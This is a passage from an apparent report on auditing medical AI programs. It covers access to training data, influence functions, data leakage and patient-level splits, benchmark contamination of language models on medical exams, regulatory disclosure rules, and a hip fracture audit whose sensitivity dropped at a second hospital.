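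One auditor has the datasheet. It gives the patients' ages, the makes of X-ray machine and the fracture rate at each hospital, and none of these looks unusual. She then tests the program on X-rays with known answers from the fifth hospital, and finds that it misses many more faint fractures than she expected from the company's results. She looks for a feature that the missed cases share. They all lack the bead, but so does every other X-ray at that hospital, so she has no reason to think of it. She can advise the hospital to add a human check or stop using the program, but she can't tell the company what to fix.

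The other auditor has the images and opens 500 at random. About 33 have a white dot, and about 23 of those are labelled as fractures. He asks a radiographer what the dots are, paints them out and runs the program on the images again. If the scores fall, he has shown that the program relies on the dots.

He could also have failed to find a bead. If only one image in 1,000 had one, a random sample of 500 would have a 39% chance of including any. People cannot see some patterns at all. The networks of Zech and colleagues could recognise a hospital from many separate regions of a chest X-ray, and an auditor looking through the images would not see how.

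To decide whether to keep using the program, the hospital mainly needs to know that it misses faint fractures there, and the datasheet and a local test were enough to show this. Liu and colleagues are right to give the training data a low priority for this decision. The training images matter much more to the company and to a regulator, because both need to know the cause, the company to repair the program and the regulator to judge which other hospitals are at risk.

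### Tracing an error back to the training cases

Influence functions estimate how much each training case contributed to a particular error, which lets an auditor search the training data more systematically than by opening images at random. The direct method is to remove one case, retrain the program and see whether the error disappears, but the wrist company would have to do this 180,000 times. Statisticians developed a shortcut in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) derives it roughly as follows.

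1. For each training case z, the loss L(z) measures how far the program's output is from the label. Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible.
2. Now give one case z a small extra weight, so that its loss counts slightly more than the others. The best parameters shift a little to fit z better.
3. Per unit of extra weight, this shift is −H⁻¹∇L(z). The gradient ∇L(z) lists how the loss on z changes with each parameter. The Hessian H is a table of second derivatives, which measure how sharply the average loss curves as the parameters move. Multiplying by its inverse makes the shift small in directions where the other cases hold the parameters firmly in place.
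4. Take a case t that the program got wrong in use. Multiplying the shift by the gradient ∇L(t) gives the effect on the loss for t:

influence of z on t = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

If the result is positive, giving z more weight makes the program worse on t, so z is a harmful case; if it is negative, z is helpful. Removing z corresponds to changing its weight by −1/n, where n is the number of training cases.

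Suppose, for example, that a program has one parameter and predicts that number for everyone. Its four training labels are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the 10 is a typing error. If the loss is half the squared difference, the best parameter is the average, 4, the gradient for each case is 4 minus its label, and H is 1. For a new patient whose true value is 2, the gradient is 2. The label 10 has a gradient of −6, so its influence on the new patient is −(2 × −6) = 12. The influences of the labels 1, 2 and 3 are −6, −4 and −2. Only the typing error has a positive influence, which means it is the only harmful label. The formula also predicts that removing it would move the parameter from 4 to 2.5. Retraining on the other three labels would give 2, so the formula gets the direction right but underestimates the change.

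The approximation is rougher for neural networks. The derivation assumes that training has found a single best solution, which is rarely true of a network. The Hessian is also far too large to compute. ResNet18, a fairly small image network, has 11 million parameters, so its Hessian would have about 121 trillion entries.

Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, tested whether the method can find wrong labels despite this. They took 11,791 handwritten digits, all fours or nines, and relabeled 20% of the nines as fours. They trained a small network on these data, then calculated each training image's average influence on the test images that the network got wrong. Nearly 90% of the changed labels scored above a threshold of 0.5, against 0.4% of the unchanged ones. A person inspecting every image above the threshold would look at about 1,100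 images, of which about 96% had wrong labels.

They then repeated the experiment with chest X-rays from CheXpert and changed 20% of the labels for fluid around the lungs from "present" to "absent". They used a ResNet18 and calculated the Hessian only for its last layer. Images with changed labels again tended to have higher scores, but their scores overlapped much more with those of the other images. For one misclassified X-ray that they examined in detail, three of the ten most harmful training images had changed labels.

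Jørgensen and colleagues consider three changed labels among ten harmful images significant because that exceeds the 20% of labels that they changed. They changed only 20% of the positive labels, so the correct comparison is more favourable. If half of the images were positive, only 10% of all labels were changed, and ten random images would include three or more of them about 7% of the time. But this is a single example, and 7% is not rare enough to rule out chance. Some of the other harmful images may also have had wrong labels, because CheXpert already contained errors. Others showed odd patterns or artefacts, which an auditor would also want to know about.

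Real label errors may be harder to find than these artificial ones. Jørgensen and colleagues introduced errors into randomly chosen labels, so many correct labels contradicted each wrong one. Wrong labels that come from one doctor's habitual mistake would agree with each other, so none would stand out.

Other results also suggest caution. Zhu and Cangelosi trained networks on random halves of four image collections and compared their outputs with those predicted from influence scores. The rank correlation was between 0.43 and 0.50, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering and 0 no relationship. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) that retraining on identical data can produce a different model, because training starts from random parameters and takes the cases in random order. If an error disappears after a case is removed, this may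 therefore be a coincidence. They propose estimating how a case changes the whole range of models that training could produce. In one of their small examples, removing a case hardly changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between training runs.

For now, influence scores are better suited to choosing which images a specialist should re-read first than to proving what caused an error. A variant called self-influence measures how strongly a training case affects the program's fit to that case. An auditor can calculate it without knowing of any errors the program has made in use. Zhu and Cangelosi calculated it for the original handwritten digits, without changing any labels, and judged 16 of the 20 highest-scoring images to be mislabelled or ambiguous.

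### Checks that the company can run for the auditor

The calculation needs the program's parameters as well as the training cases, so in practice the company would have to do it. The hospital could send the company images of the fractures the program missed, and the company could return the most harmful training images or, if it isn't allowed to share them, a description of them.

The same arrangement would work for many other checks. In a secure query service, the auditor submits a question or a piece of code, the company's computers run it on the training data, and only the result leaves the company. Liu and colleagues suggest something similar for the model. They argue that an auditor who can run the model on new cases gets most of the benefit of seeing its code and parameters, and that developers should provide a way to run it.

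An auditor can use such a service to look for duplicates. The same X-ray may be in the archive twice, perhaps because a patient moved between two of the hospitals. Duplicates give some cases extra weight in training, and if two copies have different labels, at least one of the labels is wrong. To find exact copies, a computer calculates a short code, or hash, from each file and looks for codes that occur twice. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so finding cropped or brightened copies requires comparing the images' visual features.

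The auditor can use the same technique to look for overlap between the training data and a later test, which is one form of data leakage. The fourth hospital could calculate codes for its 1,000 test images and send only the codes to the company, so neither side would have to show the other its X-rays. Without such a check, the auditor has to rely on the company's assurance that the program was not trained on the test cases.

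How much access an auditor needs depends on the question:

| Question about the training data | Least access that could answer it |
|---|---|
| How many images are of children? | Datasheet |
| Did the company discard images with plaster casts? | Data flow diagram |
| Do fracture rates differ between X-ray machines? | Query service, if the company recorded the machine for each image |
| Are any of the test cases also in the training data? | Query service |
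| How many labels are wrong? | A sample of images for specialists to re-read |
| Is there a misleading pattern that nobody recorded? | A sample of images, or all of them if the pattern is rare |

A query service answers only the questions that the auditor thinks of, and nobody would have thought to ask about the bead. Its answers can also expose private information about patients. If an auditor asks how many fractures there were among all patients, and then among all patients except one, the difference shows whether that person had a fracture. The company therefore has to restrict the answers or reduce their precision, which makes them less useful for small groups, where failures often go unnoticed. Letting an auditor view a few hundred random images on the company's premises would make up for some of what the service misses.

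### What companies disclose

Liu and colleagues expect that sharing datasheets "should not be problematic", but public documents give little sign that companies share them. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed count in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. They read the FDA's public summaries for all 691 AI devices it cleared between September 1995 and July 2023. The summaries omitted the sample size for 53.3% of the devices and patients' demographic characteristics for 95.5%.

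These figures mostly describe the studies in which manufacturers tested their devices, although Lin and colleagues write "training sample size" in their abstract. Where a summary gave a sample size, the median was 300, which would be very small for training a deep network. In their discussion, Lin and colleagues also refer to the patients on whom the algorithms were tested.

Two other reviews also cover test studies. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, looked at 903 devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024. Of these, 505 had a reported clinical performance study, and 28.7% of those studies had information on results by sex and 23.2% by age. In Japan, Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, read the package inserts of 20 approved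 radiology products. None gave the age, sex and origin of the patients in standalone tests of the software, and 16 gave only the number of cases.

None of the three reviews measured how often companies describe their training data, and companies may have told regulators more than the public documents contain. But a company that does not publish the ages of 300 test patients is unlikely to have published a full datasheet on 180,000 training images. Reporting seems to be improving. Lin and colleagues found an assessment of bias between patient groups for 19.3% of the devices cleared from 2021 onwards, compared with 2.5% of earlier ones. Even so, the case for giving the training data a low priority depends on a description of them that a hospital will usually have to request.

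### What the law requires

In its 2025 draft guidance, the US FDA asks manufacturers to explain in their applications how they collected, processed and labelled both the development data and the test data. It also encourages them to include the size, source and demographic make-up of the datasets in a public summary. The guidance is not binding and gives hospitals no right to the information.

The EU AI Act goes further. It counts most diagnostic software as high-risk, because European device law requires an outside body to assess such products. Four of its provisions deal with the training data of high-risk systems:

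- Article 10 requires providers to manage their datasets properly, which includes examining them for biases and gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.
- Article 11 and Annex IV require technical documentation. Where relevant, it must include datasheets that describe the training data, their origin, how the provider selected them, and how it labelled and cleaned them.
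- Article 13 requires instructions for the user. These must contain relevant information about the training, validation and testing data, but only "when appropriate".
- Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on sale, full access to the training, validation and testing data where they need it for their work. They may use remote access, much like the query service described above.

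Annex VII gives similar access to notified bodies, the organisations that assess a product before it goes on sale. So lawmakers thought that some auditors need the data themselves, but they did not include hospitals. A hospital is entitled to the instructions, and the detailed datasheet goes to the authorities.

Medical device companies do not yet have to meet the documentation duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 10, 11 and 13 for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028. Article 74 was not postponed, but the rules that classify a medical device as high-risk were, so authorities can probably make little use of Article 74 for such devices before then. Systems already on the market by that date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply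 by 2 August 2030. If the company starts selling the wrist program in 2027 and does not significantly change its design, it may not have to produce the documentation for years.

The EU may also reduce these duties before they apply. By August 2027 the European Commission must specify where device law already offers equal or better protection, and in those cases it can limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. These include all three articles on documentation but not the one on the authorities' right of access. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published that December, would go further. According to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025), it would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, including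 the articles on documentation and access. The 2026 amendment made this move for machinery but left medical devices in Section A.

Companies also lack detailed standards for the documentation. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned European standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then. The others were still in development.

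The 2026 amendment also adds Article 4a, which allows hospitals as well as developers to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system. One condition is that no other party gets access to the data. A company that relies on this article therefore cannot give the sensitive records to an outside auditor, but it could run the analysis itself and report the results.

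So neither American guidance nor European law gives the fifth hospital a right to see the training images. The hospital has the most leverage before it buys the program, when it can require in the contract the datasheet, the data flow diagram and an agreed number of checks on the training data.

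## What internal validation data show, and how independent they are of training

The same contract can cover results on the 20,000 X-rays that the company held back from training. Providing these results takes the company little extra work, because it calculated most of them while developing the program.

### How developers use the data

The company trains the program on the 180,000 training images in many passes and measures its error on the 20,000 validation images after each pass. This error usually falls at first, then rises when the program starts to memorise individual training images. The company then stops training or goes back to the version from the pass with the lowest error. It repeats the process with other designs and settings and keeps the version that does best on the validation images.

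The company then sets the operating point. Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 images show a fracture and the company wants a sensitivity of 90%. It lowers the threshold until the program flags 1,800 of the 2,000 fracture images. Finally, it checks calibration and corrects it if necessary. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the program's raw outputs by a single number before turning them into probabilities. The company picks the number that brings the probabilities closest to the observed frequencies.

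Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, followed this routine with nine network designs for classifying brain tumours on MRI scans. They held back 15% of the training images and used them to choose the best version from 12 training passes and to set the temperature and the threshold. Each of these choices fits the program a little more closely to the validation data, so a fair estimate of performance needs cases that played no part in them. In *Improving Liver Disease Diagnosis with SNNDeep* (2025), the researchers made all such choices on 20% of their patients and then applied them unchanged to another 20%.

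Developers with little data often use cross-validation instead. They divide the data into five parts, for example, and train five times, holding back a different part for testing each time. Chen and colleagues also count this as internal validation, and warn that its estimates tend to be too optimistic because the same data guided the choice of model. *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework* (2025) adds that the ranking of candidate models often changes from one split to another.

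### What an auditor can learn from them

The auditor should first compare the error rates on training and validation images. If the program gets 1% of the training images wrong but 12% of the validation images, it has memorised much of the training set. If it gets 12% wrong on both, the cause may be difficult images, wrong labels or a program too simple for the task, rather than memorisation.

The auditor should also ask how the company chose the operating point. The company set the threshold to produce a sensitivity of 90% on the validation data, so that figure is not a finding. The specificity at that threshold is more informative. The number of fractures used to set the threshold also matters. With 2,000 fractures, the margin of error around 90% is about 1.3 percentage points, but with 50 it would be about 8. Even a well-founded operating point can fail at a second hospital.

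Finally, the validation results provide a baseline. If the fifth hospital finds that the program misses many fractures in children, it can check whether the program also missed many in the company's own validation images. If it did, the hospital's X-ray machines are probably not the main cause. To allow this comparison, the company should report the results separately for each source hospital, age group and type of machine, along with the distribution of the scores.

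### Why a shared shortcut stays hidden

Validation images come from the same hospitals as the training images, so they contain the same spurious correlations. Radiographers at one source hospital used metal beads, for example, and a random set of 20,000 images from the same archive would include about 1,300 with a bead. Most of these would show fractures, as in the training images. A version of the program that relies on the beads will do better on this set than one that ignores them, so the company will prefer it. The pneumonia models that used signs of which hospital an image came from did well on new images from their own hospitals for the same reason.

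Vangala and colleagues trained a simple model on properties of the image files that contain no anatomy, such as the dimensions, file size and compression settings. On a collection of children's chest X-rays, the model's balanced accuracy was 0.992 in cross-validation within the training data, but 0.496 on the collection's separate test images. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares that a model gets right in each class, and guessing between two classes gives 0.5. An auditor who saw only the internal result would have thought the model nearly perfect, although it had no information about the lungs.

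A separate test set does not always expose such a shortcut. On the most widely used collection of brain tumour scans, the same kind of model reached 0.959 on the official test images, against 0.989 for the best neural network. In both the training and test sets, the scans without tumours came from one source and those with tumours from others. The networks had no access to the file properties, but they may have detected traces of the source in the pixels.

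### Models that are equal on validation data but not elsewhere

A version that uses the beads scores higher on the validation data, so most versions will learn to use them. A different problem arises when several ways of reading an X-ray work equally well. Suppose one version of the wrist program relies mainly on the edges of the bones and another on the swelling around them, and both have an AUC of 0.94. The company has no reason to prefer either. But if the fifth hospital's machine shows soft tissue poorly, only the version that relies on swelling will fail there.

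D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use the term underspecification when the data and the training procedure do not determine which of many equally accurate models comes out. They trained ten versions of a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random numbers used to start the last stage of training. The versions' AUCs were close together on 3,712 standard test images but varied more on 287 images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. A smaller test set produces more variation by itself, but the difference remained in a statistical test that allowed for this (p = 0.007). Two versions with almost the same calibration on the four familiar camera types had clearly different calibration on the new one.

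The evidence from a second program, which classifies skin conditions, is weaker. Ten versions of the program differed more in accuracy within some skin types than overall, but the variation was hard to explain by chance in only one of the four skin types tested (p = 0.03).

This distinction can help an auditor find the cause of a failure. If the company retrains the wrist program several times with different random numbers and every version fails at the fifth hospital, the cause is probably the data. If only some versions fail, the company may be able to fix the problem by choosing another version. That choice would use the hospital's cases as validation data, so a fair test of the chosen version would need new cases.

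*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that equally good medical models give some patients conflicting predictions, so those patients' results depend on an arbitrary choice of model. According to *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026), risk models with indistinguishable AUCs can assign different risks to the same patient. The simulations in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) suggest that developers need more evidence than usual to claim that one model beats another, because even two training runs of the same model can differ significantly.

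Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, examined which patients such disagreement affects most. Adu Bonsu trained a logistic regression and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict death in hospital from 39,046 intensive care admissions, and compared their AUCs in 158 subgroups of 50,650 other admissions, most of them from a database covering 208 hospitals. The difference in AUC was reliably above 0.05 in nine subgroups, eight of which consisted of heart patients. Only the broadest of these, all 3,386 patients with a cardiac diagnosis, was large enough for a firm result.

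To compare hospitals, Adu Bonsu used an index that combines the difference in AUC with the death rate. It ranged from 0.032 to 0.394 across 145 hospitals. This looks like a large variation in disagreement, but there are several reasons for caution:

- The two models were not equally good. Their overall AUCs were 0.802 and 0.753, further apart than the 0.02 that the study had set as its limit for comparable models.
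- The index rises with the death rate even where the models agree. By its formula, a hospital with no difference in AUC and a death rate of 20% would still score 0.11.
- A hospital needed only 50 test patients to be included, so part of the range is due to chance.
- The order of the subgroups was unstable. Their ranking by the index in one part of the data had almost no correlation (0.03) with their ranking by difference in AUC in another.

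The result for heart patients is a good reason to test competing models on these patients. The range between hospitals gives little information about how much the disagreement varies.

### When the same patient is on both sides of the split

So far, the validation images have at least come from different patients than the training images, but often the two sets share patients. Data leakage occurs when information from the evaluation cases reaches the model during development. A common cause is splitting the images randomly instead of by patient.

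Suppose every patient has five images, and a developer randomly assigns 80% of all images to training and 20% to testing. For any test image, each of the patient's other four images has a 20% chance of being in the test set too, so the chance that all four are there is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. About 99.8% of test images therefore show a patient who also has at least one image in the training set.

With two images per patient, the chance is still 80%. This applies to wrists, which radiographers usually X-ray from the front and the side, and *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) points out that it also applies to eyes. A program trained on the front view of a wrist might recognise an unusual bone shape in the side view and repeat the label it learned, without finding the fracture.

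Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, measured how much it inflates results to have images from the same patient in both the training and validation data. Their collection has 3,064 distinct scan images from 233 patients with three types of tumour. They trained four networks on each of two splits of the data into fifths. The first split kept all of a patient's images in the same fifth. The second assigned images at random, with each tumour type spread equally across the fifths, and 224 of the 233 patients had images in more than one fifth.

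The random split raised balanced accuracy by 3.2 to 4.6 percentage points. For one network, it rose from 93.9% to 98.2%, which cut apparent errors by about 70%. The same network's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, fell from 0.032 to 0.003. A buyer relying on the random split would have underestimated the network's calibration error on new patients by a factor of about ten.

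The models may have recognised the scanner or its settings rather than the patients, since images from one patient share both. Li and Oluwadare tried to separate these causes by keeping the test images fixed and adding to the training data either other images of the test patients or the same number of images of other patients with the same type of tumour. Images of the test patients raised balanced accuracy by 0.2 to 5.9 points in four comparisons, but only one increase was significant after correction for multiple tests. The cause remains unknown, and this experiment could not have identified it, because the added images of the test patients also shared scanner settings with the test images.

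Other studies have found much larger effects. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit* cites an experiment in which splitting brain scans by image inflated the accuracy of detecting Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease by 29% to 55%. For microscope images of tissue, *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) cites an inflation of up to 41 percentage points. The effect is probably larger when the disease is hard to see, because recognising the patient then helps a model more.

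Removing duplicate images is not enough to make a test set independent of the training set. Vangala and colleagues found that 460 of the 1,600 official test images in their main collection had a near-identical copy in the training set. When they removed these, the networks' balanced accuracy rose by 0.009 on average. This does not show that the leakage was harmless, because removing copies does not remove other images of the same patient. Of the 201 test images that they could trace to a patient, 192 had another image of that patient in the training set. An auditor should therefore ask the company whether it split the 200,000 images by patient or by image, even if the company says there are no duplicates.

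### Degrees of independence

Evaluation cases can share images, patients, hospitals or a period with the training data, and the developer may or may not have used them to make choices. Independence is therefore a matter of degree:

| Cases used to evaluate the wrist program | Patients also in training? | Hospitals also in training? | Did the company use them to choose a version? |
|---|---|---|---|
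| Random 10% of the images | Very often | Yes | Yes |
| Random 10% of the patients | No | Yes | Yes |
| A later year at the source hospitals | Some, unless the company excludes them | Yes | No |
| The fourth hospital, tested once | Very few | No | No |
| The fourth hospital, tested after every change | Very few | No | Yes |

The X-rays from the later year are a borderline case. They come from the same source as the validation data, but they are previous test data if someone used them only to evaluate the finished program. They can show whether performance has declined since training, for example because a hospital has bought a new machine. They can't reveal the problem with the beads if the radiographers still use them. Some patients from the training data will also have come back. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) rejects splits by time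 for this reason and splits by patient instead. A company can split by both time and patient by using only patients from the later year who are not in the training data.

The last row shows how a good test set can lose some of its value. Suppose the company tries 20 versions of the program, each with a true sensitivity of 85%, on the fourth hospital's X-rays and reports the best result. With only 100 fractures in the test, each version's measured sensitivity will typically be off by three or four percentage points. If the versions' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would on average appear to have a sensitivity of about 92%. With 2,000 fractures, it would be about 86.5%. Real versions make many of the same errors, so the inflation would be smaller.

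It is uncertain how much harm such repeated use does in practice. Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs for two popular image benchmarks, and models did worse on them than on the old ones. Vangala and colleagues, who cite this experiment, attribute the drop to repeated use of the old test sets, but Recht and colleagues thought it more likely that the new photographs were slightly harder. The fourth hospital's X-rays no longer give a fair estimate after 20 trials, but they can still expose a reliance on beads, because that hospital doesn't use beads.

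Chen and colleagues recommend keeping the test data hidden from the developers and freezing the program before anyone collects or reveals the data. An auditor can ask when the company froze the final version and how many versions it tried on the test cases.

### Medical exams that a language model may have read

Some medical AI systems are language models, which are trained on large amounts of text. Developers often report how many medical exam questions such a model answers correctly. Many of these questions have been on the internet for years, so they may be in the training data, a problem called benchmark contamination. Outsiders can rarely check for it directly, because many developers do not disclose their training data.

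In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) looked for indirect evidence that 12 models had seen test questions in training, using 2,576 multiple-choice questions from three public collections. They showed each model only the answer choices and asked it to write the question. A separate language model then judged whether the result tested the same knowledge as the original. The models reconstructed between 9% and 27% of the questions. On average, they correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the others.

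This may reflect contamination, but a model can also work out a question from its answer choices. If the four choices are nerves of the arm, for instance, the question probably asks which nerve an injury has damaged. Nananukul and Kejriwal had a language model inspect 120 successful reconstructions in two independent runs. In both runs, it classed 107 as inferable from the choices and ordinary medical knowledge, and found none with a distinctive detail of the original. The difference in accuracy may also arise because some questions are easier both to answer and to reconstruct. When Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question, those that could reconstruct it were not significantly more likely to answer it correctly.

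They also tested memory more directly by giving the models the first half of 180 questions and asking for the rest, sometimes naming the collection that the question came from. A model that had memorised the text should do better with the name. The average overlap with the true ending was about 22 out of 100 with or without the name, and nearly word-for-word endings were rare (10 of 2,160 attempts with the name and 4 without).

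A model that fails a completion test may still have seen the questions, since it may remember an answer without remembering the wording. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that models deliberately trained on medical exam questions reproduced only 14% to 21% of the answer options that had been removed from those questions. The test may therefore miss most of the questions a model has seen. *MedFact* (2025), a collection of Chinese medical texts for testing fact-checking, relies on a similar test. The models' continuations had almost no overlap with the originals, but the paper is too confident in taking this as strong evidence that the models had not seen the texts.

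Another method is to compare old questions with ones that appeared after a model's training data ends. *PersianMedQA* (2025) did this with Iranian residency exams from 2011 to 2024. Accuracy on the questions from 2023 and 2024, which were too recent to be in most of the models' training data, was about the same as on earlier ones. This is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a model reproducing text. But exams vary in difficulty from year to year, and the paper attributes a dip in 2020 and 2021 to harder questions. This variation could hide a small advantage from contamination.

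The multiple-choice format may be a bigger reason than contamination to distrust these scores. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer choices, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and doctors rarely have a list of four answers to choose from. An auditor can avoid both problems by giving the model unpublished cases from the hospital's own records and asking for a diagnosis without offering answer choices.

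## What previous test data show about errors and patient subgroups

The wrist company's validation images come from the same hospitals as its training images, so good results on them may not hold elsewhere. The fourth hospital's 1,000 X-rays are more useful for finding failure modes because they were not used to develop the program and two specialists agreed on an answer for every case, including the 730 wrists the program did not flag. Counting missed fractures requires such answers, and hospitals seldom check every unflagged patient in everyday care.

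It also helps that the X-rays come from a different hospital. In *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, Petrick, Chen and colleagues at the FDA (2023) prefer external validation, in which the test cases come from other hospitals or at least from a later period.

### From single errors to a failure mode

Liu and colleagues recommend starting with an exploratory error analysis, in which the auditor examines every miss and every false alarm for shared features. In the fourth hospital's test, the program missed 10 fractures, and the auditor sees a plaster cast in six of those images. She then needs to know how common plaster is, because if 60% of all the fractures were in plaster, she would expect to find it in about six of the 10 misses. She therefore checks the 90 fractures that the program caught and finds plaster in only four, so the program missed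 six of the 10 fractures in plaster.

Nobody had recorded which wrists were in plaster, so the auditor found the subgroup through the errors and then had to label it across the whole test set. She can also choose subgroups before looking at any errors. Age and sex are usually in the records already. Other groups, such as hairline fractures or fractures near a joint, come from clinical knowledge of the task, and a specialist has to label them. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, call this approach schema completion. Labelling takes specialists a long time, so Liu and colleagues suggest using the risk scores from the mapping stage to decide which groups to label first.

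An auditor needs both a list of subgroups drawn up in advance and a review of the errors. A specialist who writes such a list will leave out whatever nobody has thought of, and new treatments can make an old list incomplete. But an auditor who only reads errors may miss a pattern, and a rare but dangerous kind of fracture may not appear among the errors at all. If that fracture is on the list, she at least finds out that the test contained only two such cases.

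Reviewing the errors also reveals wrong labels. Suppose the specialists re-read the 180 false alarms and decide that five of those wrists were broken. If they correct only these five labels, the program's results can only improve, because they have not looked for wrong labels among the cases where the program and the label agreed. A fair correction requires re-reading a random sample of those cases too.

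### The hip fracture audit

The worked example for the 2022 framework is an audit of a program that detects fractures of the upper thigh bone on pelvic X-rays. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) used X-rays taken at the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia between 2005 and 2015, each split into a left and a right hip. The training and development set had 45,786 hips, 11% of them broken. Another 4,577 hips, from emergency patients who were not in the development set, were available for testing.

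The researchers took unusual care to establish the ground truth, combining the radiology reports with later scans, surgical records and at least six months of follow-up. Surgery confirmed the diagnosis for 91.4% of the 640 fractures in the test data.

The team drew 200 broken and 200 unbroken hips at random from these cases and gave the images to five radiologists. The program's AUC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for the radiologists together. The comparison put the radiologists at some disadvantage, because they had no information about the patient beyond the emergency setting, and an answer of "likely fracture, needs further imaging" counted as no fracture. When the team counted all uncertain answers that leaned towards a fracture as positive, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985.

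At its operating point of 0.62, the program missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm, an error rate of 2.5%. Its sensitivity was 95.5% and its specificity 99.5%, both higher than any doctor's in the study.

The auditors had scored the possible risks beforehand, from 1 to 4 for severity and from 1 to 4 for frequency. They left out the usual third score, for how easily staff would notice a failure, because most of the failures would have been hard to notice in the existing routine. They then compared the program with the radiologists in groups chosen in advance. Some of the results were:

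| Group | Cases | Program's AUC | Radiologists' AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hips | 400 | 0.994 | 0.969 |
| Patients over 80 | 225 | 0.988 | 0.967 |
| Severely displaced fractures | 74 | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| Fractures across the neck of the thigh bone | 23 | 0.984 | 0.982 |
| Subtle fractures | 9 | 0.964 | 0.982 |

The team saw nothing clearly abnormal in these groups. A radiologist then reviewed the ten errors and noticed that several of the hips had abnormal bones or joints. The team checked all 400 cases and found six such hips, with either Paget's disease, which disturbs the internal structure of bone, or a badly deformed joint head. The program was wrong about three of the six, missing two fractures and raising its only false alarm.

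The program missed another fracture even though the broken pieces had moved so far apart that a doctor would be very unlikely to overlook it. Saliency maps suggested that the program relied on the inner edge of the bone, which forms part of a smooth curve that radiologists also check. In this patient, the displaced pieces happened to form a plausible curve, although the outer edge was plainly broken. The team did not draw a firm conclusion from a single case, and saliency maps have known weaknesses.

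That fracture also shows that a program can miss fractures despite a high AUC. The AUC was 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures, so the missed one must have scored higher than practically every healthy hip. The program still did not flag it because its score was below 0.62.

### The same program at another hospital

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also ran the unchanged program on 81 hips from Stanford University Medical Center in California, 40 of them broken. The AUC was 0.980, not significantly lower than in Adelaide. But at the same operating point, the program caught only 30 of the 40 fractures, a sensitivity of 75.0%, down from 95.5% in Adelaide. Forty fractures are a small sample, but the 95% confidence interval, about 59% to 87%, lies entirely below the Adelaide result. The researchers concluded that the program would be clinically unusable at Stanford at this operating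 point.

The AUC could not reveal the problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose four fractures at the first hospital score 0.98, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the healthy hips all score below 0.4. At the second hospital, the fractures score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the healthy hips all score below 0.2. Every fracture scores higher than every healthy hip at the same hospital, so both AUCs are 1. But at an operating point of 0.62, the program detects all four fractures at the first hospital and only two at the second.

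To get the sensitivity at Stanford back above 95%, the team had to lower the operating point from 0.62 to 0.0001. The sensitivity was then 97.4% and the specificity 87.8%, with five false alarms among the 41 healthy hips. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because the team chose the new operating point on the same 81 images.

The fifth hospital should therefore look first in the wrist program's test results for the sensitivity and specificity at the company's recommended operating point. If a report gives only the AUC at a second hospital, readers can't tell whether the program would have been usable there.

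Programs can also raise too many false alarms. Liu and colleagues reproduce older results for a program that looks for diabetic eye disease, from ten groups of patients outside its development data. Sensitivity was at least 91.8% in every group, but specificity ranged from 73.3% to 92.2%. Of every 100 patients who did not need a referral, the program would have referred about 27 in the group with the lowest specificity and about 8 in the group with the highest.

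Drops in performance at new hospitals are well documented, both in research studies, including those in the review that Vallée cites, and for some individual programs. In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) cite a widely discussed program from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program's performance varied between hospitals and was worse where sepsis, cancer and other illnesses were more common.

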